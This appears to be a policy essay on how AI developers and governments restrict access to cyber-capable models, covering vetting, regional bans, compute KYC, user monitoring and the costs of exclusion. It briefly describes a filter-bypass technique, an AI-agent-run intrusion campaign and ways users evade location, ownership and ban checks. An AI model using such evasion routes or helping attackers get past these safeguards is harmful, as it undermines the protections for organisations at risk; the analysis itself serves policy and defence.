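The administration feared that hostile actors would get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with filters added, so a technique that defeated all the filters would have given the public much of what Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. On 12 June officials may not have known how much of the filtering the reported technique could bypass. If an attack could follow within hours, a short suspension while they found out would be a reasonable precaution.

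Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order. Security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic mainly objected that the evidence was too weak. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them.

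Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reached it too. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

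The company also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The order therefore received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary licence application, which three other departments can review.

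Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order barred a British hospital's security team but not an American ransomware gang, and a foreign intelligence service could probably have found an American to open an account. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd to ban British users while favouring sales of advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, expected many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China because of the order.

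The order worked as an emergency stop because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. A request might not have been enough, since Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Export law let the government compel the company, but that law covers access by foreigners, which may be why the order was written in a way that Anthropic could not apply.

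### The approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to a small group of partners approved by the administration. The company limited access at the government's request. About 20 customers had approval, and OpenAI did not name them.

OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI still accepted a gradual release because the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. But it said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default, and it expected wider availability within weeks.

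The restriction was temporary. By December, even individuals with Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two cybersecurity tiers, could use Sol, and they got fewer refusals than ordinary users.

A list of 20 customers is far easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners, because OpenAI only has to recognise 20 organisations. But someone has to choose them, and the government and OpenAI published neither the names nor any criteria with the announcement. A company outside the group could not tell whether it had been considered and rejected or never considered.

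### Anthropic's rules on regions and ownership

Anthropic's terms already excluded users in certain regions, including China. In September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies controlled from those regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that such companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Singapore was a common choice. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the new rule applied to any company more than half owned from an excluded region, wherever it operated and even if it used Claude through another company's cloud.

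Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies located abroad still face this pressure. The concern is plausible for a technology group based in Beijing and less convincing for a Chinese-owned restaurant chain in Paris that wants help with its menus, but the ownership rule excludes both.

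Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that people and businesses in unsupported regions cannot use Claude, nor can companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions. Anthropic may ask for an identity check after someone uses Claude from an unsupported region or resells access without permission.

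EconoTimes describes the policy as depending on where people are, not on their citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin would be eligible. This may explain why users reported different results after showing a Chinese passport. One said that Anthropic accepted the passport and later withdrew access. Another reported passing a review on 31 October and losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Others said they kept their accounts. These reports don't show how consistently Anthropic applies the policy, because they come from the users themselves and Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures.

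Business customers and schools also have to follow the regional rules. Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, a school and its users may use Claude only as the regional policy allows, and the school must cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A pupil at an American school who goes home to Shanghai for the summer would presumably have to stop using Claude while there. The school knows where the pupil's family lives but probably doesn't know where the pupil is on a given day.

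### What evidence a provider can obtain

Resellers can completely hide a user's location by routing requests through a server abroad. A provider can also misjudge a user's location when nobody is trying to deceive it.

| Attribute | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A passport or national identity card | It may not reveal a second nationality, and it does not show where the holder lives |
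| Present location | A network address, or a phone's location if the user shares it | A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server in another country |
| Residence | A residence permit, utility bill or bank statement; the country that issued the payment card | People move, documents can be edited, and a relative may pay |
| Ownership | Company registers, shareholder lists and the company's own declaration | A nominee may hold shares for someone else, and some registers are not public |
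| Control | Voting rights, board members and contracts | A private agreement can give a small shareholder the final say |
| Headquarters | The registered address and annual accounts | A company can register in one country while its managers work in another |

A network address is the easiest evidence of a user's location to collect, because every request includes one, but it is also the easiest to change. A provider can instead look for contradictions, such as an account with a Singapore address, a payment card from Shenzhen and activity only during Chinese office hours. That pattern also fits a Chinese consultant who has just moved to Singapore, which is in the same time zone as Beijing. Such contradictions are therefore a reason to ask for proof of residence, but they are not enough evidence to close the account.

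Ownership is also difficult to use because people can calculate it in different ways. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Beijing company only 36% of the software firm. Yet the Beijing company controls both, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the software firm's other owners. A provider has to choose a method and then find the shareholder lists of companies in three jurisdictions.

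A customer's ownership can also change. A start-up that was independent when it opened its account may sell 51% of itself to an excluded company a year later. The provider may not be able to detect the sale from the start-up's requests, so it will be relying on an outdated approval unless it repeats the check or requires customers to report a change of owner.

### Checks by companies that rent out computing power

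A Chinese AI company that can't use an American model may instead rent American chips in a foreign data centre and train its own. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

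In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a similar draft rule. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider would have had to establish each customer's nationality before it knew whether the rest of the rule applied.

Later rules required chip buyers and sellers to do some of the checking. Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January required buyers of certain advanced chips to have "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorised remote use. The exporter also had to list remote users that were in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company had its headquarters in one of them. In May BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips depended on where the parent company had its headquarters, even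 if the subsidiary was elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

This still allowed a Chinese company to rent chips that someone else owned. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls. BIS (2026) announced in November that a new rule would bring the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

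The rule took effect on 19 November and applies to the chips, not directly to each session in which somebody uses them. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A licence is also needed if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts to serve such companies above the threshold. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not abandon it.

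The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The largest laboratories use far more than that to train a new model, though a small firm needs far fewer to run a chatbot.

Buyers can evade a limit on quantity by smurfing, as they did with the limits on cold medicine. The rule counts linked data centres together, so one operator can't get around the limit by dividing a customer's work among its own buildings. But a Chinese company might still rent 500 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run copies of a finished model on them. The limit therefore seems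 more effective against training than against use.

The rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The exporter of the chips may know the data centre but not the cloud company that rents space there, or that company's customers. Because wilful blindness counts as knowledge, the exporter has good reason to ask the data centre for a list of customers.

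The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption depends on what the chips are used for, although the rule otherwise depends on who the customer is. A data centre that relies on it needs to know what the customer runs on the chips, because the same chips can later be used to train a language model.

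### When a rule is finer than the evidence

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. They can use that time to ask customers for ownership records and separate the computing power each group uses. Anthropic, by contrast, had to comply immediately in June with a rule about an attribute it had never recorded for most of its users.

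A provider can restrict access only by attributes it can verify. If a rule restricts access by nationality but the provider knows only people's network addresses, it has to admit some people who are barred or shut out some who are allowed. Shutting out too many people is much safer for the company because of the penalties for breaking an export order, which is why Americans lost access to Fable 5 under an order that applied only to foreigners.

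Governments and developers can avoid this by choosing attributes that the provider has already checked, such as membership of a list of approved organisations, or by giving the provider time to collect new evidence. For nationality, they would also have to decide how the provider would learn about people who use the model through someone else's software. For example, Anthropic could not ask the Chicago company's Canadian programmer for a passport without knowing that the programmer existed.

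## Detecting and removing users after they are admitted

An identity check or a professional record describes an applicant only at the time they apply. Someone else can later take over the account, and an honest tester may go into debt or fall out with their employer. A provider that hosts its own model can keep checking users because every request passes through its servers. How much it sees depends largely on what it has promised customers about their data.

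### From a first warning to a ban

Suppose a provider has approved a six-person cybersecurity testing firm for permissive access to its model. The provider records each request with the account, time and network address. Software then compares this record with the purpose the firm gave in its application. Scanning a client's website fits that purpose, but spending a week asking about the network of a hospital that isn't a client does not.

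The provider also looks for other accounts that the same people may control. Someone who divides a task among five accounts may look harmless in each, and closing one would leave the other four. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence of a link than a shared network address, because thousands of students may use one university's connection.

People have to investigate the software's warnings, because most will concern legitimate users. In the earlier example, about 95 of 95,000 approved accounts leaked. If the software flags 90% of the leaked accounts and only 1% of the others, it produces about 86 correct warnings and 949 false ones. Suspending every flagged account would shut out about 11 legitimate users for each leaked account.

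A provider can also limit an account while it investigates. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access to its Cyber Verification Program. It could therefore restore the normal safeguards while it asks the testing firm about the hospital, which would harm an innocent firm much less than a ban would.

Users can appeal effectively only if they know roughly what they are accused of. For example, the provider can tell a firm that it appeared to target a network outside its approved work, without revealing which signals led to the warning. Ideally, someone other than the original investigator decides the appeal.

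The provider has to keep personal data about banned users to recognise them if they apply again, and European data protection law limits how long it may keep that data. If a ban was a mistake, the record will cause the provider to refuse an innocent person again.

### What zero data retention hides

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want a provider to keep none of their data. Under zero data retention, software can still check each request as it arrives and block it, but the provider then discards the text and can't compare requests over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

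This is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for the Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may be visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

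Retention is also a condition of the Cyber Verification Program, whichever model a member uses. However, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications, according to its *Covered Models*. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can also use the program with zero retention, but only for internal work.

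This exception seems a modest risk for an ordinary company, because Fable's usual safeguards still apply. A vetted organisation with an exemption is subject to fewer safeguards and leaves no stored history, so Anthropic depends heavily on its original judgement of the organisation and on the organisation's supervision of its own staff.

Under zero retention, Anthropic may still keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, according to the company's *API and data retention*. That helps when a single request is suspicious enough to trigger a flag, but not when the requests are suspicious only as a series. Even under ordinary retention, if someone spreads an attack over three months and triggers no flag, an investigator may find only the last 30 days of it.

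### Monitoring conversations that the provider's staff cannot read

Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed systems that let software look for patterns across requests while keeping the text from the companies' employees.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

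When the software finds a worrying pattern, it sends the customer an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic calls this alert a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the safety cases that engineers write. As an example of why such monitoring is needed, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

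OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The conversations stay in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under a key that only the customer holds. The main difference is that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

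| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Can software compare requests over time? | Who receives the warning | Can the provider's staff read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | With the provider or cloud platform | Yes | The provider | Flagged conversations |
| Zero data retention | Normally nowhere after the reply | No | The provider, about single requests | Normally no |
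| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | Yes | The customer | No |
| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under the customer's key | Yes | The customer in full; OpenAI in outline | Only if the customer shares it |

If a thief steals a bank's key, Anthropic's arrangement should work well, because the bank wants the thief out and knows which employees should be using the key. But if the customer is a shell company, the alert goes to the people whose use triggered it. Anthropic still checks their individual requests, but it would have to rely on its vetting to keep such companies out of the scheme.

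OpenAI can act against a dishonest customer, but it has to rely on limited evidence. An authorised tester and an intruder could trigger alerts with the same attack type and severity. The customer can share the conversation to show that it did nothing wrong, although a law firm may have a duty to keep the conversation confidential.

The customer also needs people to answer the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank probably has security staff on duty all night, but a six-person firm might not see a Friday evening alert until Monday.

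OpenAI can also end zero retention for a particular customer on particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It can then keep the conversations its software flags and let staff read them. It has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair but alerts a customer who is misusing the model. For its most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI allows zero retention only with Private Safety Processing. This is stricter than Anthropic's exception, which lets vetted organisations use the Cyber Verification Program without any monitoring across requests.

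Customers still have to trust that only software reads their text. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses technologies that could provide evidence of this. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer that its operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets the customer verify which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are a problem because each one replaces the program the customer verified.

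### Tying access to a person or device

A provider can prevent some misuse by making access harder to steal. A passkey replaces the password with a secret cryptographic key. To log in, the user's device signs a fresh challenge from the website without revealing the key. The passkey works only with the genuine site's address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. Some passkeys synchronise between a person's devices, while a hardware key keeps the secret inside a small physical device the user must have at hand.

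Programs can't touch a hardware key, so they need another kind of credential. A traditional API key works for anyone who copies it until its owner cancels it. With short-lived credentials, the program proves its identity to the company's own systems and receives a pass that soon expires. A thief who copies a one-hour pass halfway through its life has 30 minutes to use it, while one who copies a key that must be changed every seven days could have up to a week. Limiting access to approved network addresses, as for GPT-6 Cyber, adds another obstacle.

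None of these measures stops a willing seller. The owner of an account can approve each login for the buyer, and an employee can run a buyer's requests from an approved office on an approved laptop. The provider would see the right device and address, so it could detect the sale only from the requests themselves or from a change in how the account is used.

Tying access to a device still makes that access less convenient to sell, because the owner has to stay involved. A provider could make selling harder by asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times. Someone paid to pass a single identity check would then have to be available for months. Honest users would face the same interruptions, so this seems reasonable only for the most sensitive access.

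### How quickly a banned user comes back

The effect of a ban depends on how long the misuse lasted and how soon the person gets another account. If detection takes T days on average and a replacement takes R days, a determined attacker has access for this share of the time:

T / (T + R)

| Days until the ban | Days to replace the account | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
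| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 17% |

In this example, faster detection or slower replacement alone leaves the attacker with access at least half the time. Combining them cuts that to about a sixth of the time.

A short attack may be over before the user is banned. If the chance of detection is the same in every hour and detection takes T days on average, an attack that takes L days finishes before the ban with probability e^(−L/T). For a 12-hour attack, that probability is about 95% when detection takes ten days on average, 61% when it takes one day and 0.2% when it takes two hours. A two-month project also has about a 0.2% chance of finishing before the ban when detection takes ten days on average. But someone who has saved the model's earlier answers can continue the project under a new account, so they lose only the time and money needed to replace the old one.

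The companies' threat reports describe individual cases and do not seem to give a typical detection time. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a Chinese state espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. In one case described earlier, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. In another, the operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of a ban.

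If detection typically took three weeks and replacement took three days, an attacker would have access about 88% of the time. But these figures come from unrelated cases, and the reports leave out misuse that nobody noticed, so the real average time to detection could be longer.

Counts of removed accounts, such as the pool of nearly 5,000 that Alibaba quickly replaced, are even harder to interpret. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can contain a few accounts or thousands. A rising number of bans could mean better detection or more attackers. A more useful measure would be how many of the people behind the banned accounts came back, and how soon.

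### Warning other providers

Someone Anthropic bans can apply to OpenAI the same day. Providers can make this harder by sharing indicators (technical traces such as network addresses or attack patterns). They already share some informally, as Anthropic's investigation of the February 2026 distillation campaigns showed. A shared list of banned people would go further, much as the pseudoephedrine register combined pharmacies' logbooks.

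Laws limit what providers can share. In the European Union, a network address can count as personal data, so a provider needs a legal ground for passing it on. Preventing fraud can be such a ground, but the provider may share only what that purpose requires. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged signs of cyberattacks if they first removed personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The law was written for attacks on computers, so it offers little help to a provider that wants to share a suspicious question about biological viruses.

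Competition law is another obstacle to cooperation between providers. Rivals can usually warn each other about a fraudster, but an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like a boycott. A shared blacklist would also spread mistakes, because one provider's mistaken ban could lock a researcher out of every leading model. It therefore seems safer for each provider to investigate a warning and make its own decision. Zero retention also limits cooperation, because a provider can't share a pattern it couldn't detect.

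### One account per person without a name

Personhood credentials could make bans last without requiring users to reveal who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed them in 2024 in *Personhood Credentials*, mainly as a way to distinguish people from AI systems online. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that someone is a real person who doesn't already have its credential, then gives them one. The person's device uses it to create a different pseudonym for each website, along with a cryptographic proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential.

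An AI provider would see the same pseudonym each time a person tried to open an account, so it could limit each person to one account and recognise anyone it had banned. It wouldn't learn the person's name. The issuer couldn't see which services the person used, and two services couldn't match their pseudonyms even if they cooperated.

This privacy protection reduces safety, because a ban at one provider would not carry over to another and investigators could not trace a pseudonym to a suspect. A provider could also ask for a passport, but that would give up much of the privacy the credential was meant to protect.

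The limit also weakens as the number of issuers grows. If a provider accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to open five accounts. Relying on a single issuer would close this gap but give that issuer power over who can take part in online life. People can also sell or rent out their credentials, as the trade in Worldcoin iris scans showed. Adler and colleagues discuss these risks and suggest measures such as making credentials expire, which would force a buyer to go back to the seller.

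Worldcoin, now called World, began offering its iris-based credential in the United States in 2025. In May of that year, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. The European Union has required its member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is meant to let people prove a single fact, such as their age, without showing a whole document, but it does not by itself limit anyone to one account.

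A credential that nobody could sell or replace would also make wrongful bans more serious. Someone banned by mistake today can sometimes open a new account with another email address, but they couldn't do that if the provider identified users by their irises.

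## What user restrictions cost and whom they shut out

A mistaken ban harms someone who already had access. Many more people never get access, and nearly all of them are harmless. In the earlier example, the check turned away about 5,000 legitimate applicants to stop nine malicious ones. That figure doesn't include people who read the requirements and give up, people excluded because of their country, or people who pass but whose documents later leak.

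### Independent researchers and small firms

Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access but not for either of Anthropic's higher tiers. Some of the other obstacles have little to do with trust. Anthropic accepts only paying customers, so a volunteer who maintains free software has to buy something before applying. Most firms that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock cannot join yet, because Bedrock does not support the human review of flagged requests that the programme requires. Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join, but a three-person firm seems unlikely to have negotiated one. Even after approval, the filters may block permitted work. Freelance testers lose income while they deal with these obstacles, unlike a bank's salaried security staff.

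By June, Project Glasswing had admitted or chosen about 200 organisations. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people needed such tools. If the number was 200,000, the programme had reached one in 1,000. That share has probably grown since October, when Anthropic opened its Mythos models to individual defenders.

### Biologists and chemists

Biologists lost more than programmers did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its filters caught almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker Opus model. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August Anthropic rewrote its filters' rules, which cut fallbacks to Opus by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology now mostly get through, but those about virology and toxicology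 do not.

Those two fields show why a finer rule is hard to write. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic's tests also found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere.

Three weeks after loosening the filters, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists at universities and non-profit institutes, but it still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, which were not its best at biology. In September, Fable 5.1 still sent flagged life-science research to Opus 5, according to R&D World.

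Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, and some of Anthropic's test results give an idea of what those without it are missing. On a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. Scientists in general therefore lose almost nothing by being unvetted. A biologist whose requests keep going to an Opus model could lose far more, since Opus 5.5 scored only 58.7%. These scores are a rough guide, because a general science test may contain little of the biology that the filters block.

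OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. It offers relief to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so it doesn't help a biologist who is between jobs.

### People in excluded countries

Regional bans apply regardless of purpose. A cardiologist in Shanghai may not use Claude, and neither may a weapons laboratory. The laboratory can probably get access through a reseller, so the ban does the most harm to people who obey it.

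Researchers' use of unofficial services, known as shadow APIs, suggests considerable demand. Zhang and colleagues found 187 papers that had relied on them, and they could find only projects with public code. Some of those researchers may have wanted a lower price, so the count doesn't measure how many had no lawful alternative. The services often supplied a different or weaker model than they advertised, so the ban may also have put wrong results into the scientific literature.

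Attackers anywhere can reach hospitals, banks and power companies outside the first partner countries. The 150 or so organisations that joined Glasswing in June were based in more than 15 countries, so most countries had none. Many of the new partners make software that others depend on. When one of them repairs a flaw, every customer that installs the update benefits, including those in countries with no access to the model. But a health ministry that wrote its own hospital software gets no such benefit unless somebody there can test it.

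Information about flaws also spread unevenly within the United States. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that community and regional banks without access to Mythos received findings from larger banks that had it. Anthropic originally required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, but by June it allowed them to warn regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public if they followed the usual responsible disclosure practices. This was an easy way to reduce the harm of exclusion, because a small bank can install a fix without using Mythos.

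### People without accepted documents

The World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) reports that about 800 million people, one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity. The number was 850 million in 2021 and a billion in 2017.

An AI developer's identity check shuts out only some of the people who lack an ID. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* reports that more than half of them are children whose births nobody registered, and Claude is for adults. That leaves at most about 400 million adults. Many of them may not be online anyway, since 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

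Requiring ID excludes some groups more than others. Only about 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have an ID, and in nine countries there the share is below 70%. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one, so a developer that asks everyone for the same document will unintentionally exclude more women than men there.

The World Bank's figures also leave out people whose documents the developer won't accept. A refugee with temporary papers has proof of identity, but Anthropic does not accept temporary paper documents.

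Digital credentials could make forgery harder, but they would exclude more people for now. Between 2.8 and 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital ID that works for online transactions. Even in the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults reported having it. A developer could accept either a digital ID or a physical document, but forgers would then choose whichever was easier to fake.

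### Leaks of identity documents

People who pass an identity check also take on a privacy risk. Some Claude users worried about their data being stored and used for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. The data may reach thieves as well as Persona, Anthropic and the courts.

In September 2026 a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling access to scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the total grew by almost 400,000 in a day and that the sellers said they had been copying new data for over a year. The source appears to have been IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks customers' documents for businesses such as car-rental firms and entertainment venues. IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. Few people saw the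 notice at first because the page included an instruction for search engines not to list it, according to Smalley (2026) in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*.

IDScan's own numbers are much smaller than the sellers'. The company told state authorities that hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licences (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A later filing listed 13 million people (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). The sellers may have exaggerated, counted several scans of the same person or added data from elsewhere. IDScan also had not finished its investigation, so its estimate could rise.

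Other leaks needed no hacking. In November 2025, researchers found about a billion records from 26 countries in a database that anyone could open. They attributed it to IDMerit, which verifies identities for financial companies (Bîzgă, 2026, *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records*). One person can have many records, and TechRadar's *Massive global data breach sees over a billion records exposed* reports that the number of people affected may be low.

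Identity data held by governments also leaks. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* mentions a 2026 breach at the French agency that issues identity documents, which affected 11.7 million people, and a leak of 45 million records, including ID scans and selfies, from Argentina's national identity system.

None of these organisations checks Claude's users, so the leaks show the general risk of the business, not how well Persona protects its data. As a rough estimate of the harm, suppose that all 100,000 applicants in the earlier example submit a document, and that each year there is a 1% chance that all the documents leak. On average, 1,000 people a year would have their documents exposed, or about 110 for each of the nine malicious applicants turned away. That could still be worthwhile if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital, but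 it is much harder to justify if all nine could buy an account the next day.

Deleting the images sooner would limit how much a thief could take in one break-in. If applicants arrive steadily and the company keeps each image for a month instead of a year, a single theft exposes about a twelfth as many people. Early deletion would help much less against thieves who stay in the system and copy each image as it arrives, as the Nexus sellers claimed to have done.

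Leaked documents also weaken identity checks everywhere, because each company that loses them adds to the supply of real details for deceiving the others.

Some checks could use zero-knowledge proofs instead of collecting documents. Gizmodo's *Identity Verification Is Broken* describes these as a way to prove a single fact, such as being over 21, without revealing anything else. A developer that wants to be able to report users to the police would still need to know who they are.

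### A few companies and one government decide

OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may use their strongest security tools, and applicants have little recourse. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and its guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a certificate, but it does little for someone the reviewers misjudged, because the same company decides again.

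Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. It sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs, and which now runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival that wants to build a similar scanner on the same model needs Anthropic's approval. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused a competitor for this reason, but outsiders could hardly tell, since it does not publish its refusals. Claude Security does give firms some of the benefit of Mythos without requiring them to join the vetted programme.

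The US government's role also creates problems for other countries. US officials help review applications for Specialized Access, so a German company that tests power grids may have to tell a foreign government about gaps in its ability to test the German grid. When Mythos 5 returned after the June shutdown, only American organisations regained access at first.

Shevlane suggested addressing this concentration of power by having governments or independent bodies set the rules. That would remove the commercial conflict, but the June order shows that a government can also act abruptly and give few reasons. An independent body with published criteria and a duty to explain refusals would address both problems. It would also need staff who understand the work and whom companies trust with their secrets.

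### The defenders' head start

Restricting access mainly gives defenders time. If they get a model before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or roughly 200 each. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, criminals could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

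Anthropic's total is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it found in Firefox, but Anthropic says checking, reporting and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck. Large American banks rushed to deal with the flaws Mythos found in their systems, according to Tolomia, and the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the banks' chief executives to discuss the risks.

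The head start's benefit depends on how long it lasts and how quickly defenders fix flaws. Using invented repair rates, the table shows what share of 10,000 flaws defenders would fix before attackers got an equally capable model.

| Repairs per week | Three-month head start | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| 300 | 39% | 78% | 100% |
| 600 | 78% | 100% | 100% |

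Fixing flaws twice as fast achieves as much as doubling the head start, so paying people to fix free software may do as much good as stricter vetting, without shutting anyone out. Anthropic seems to agree, since it plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write the fixes.

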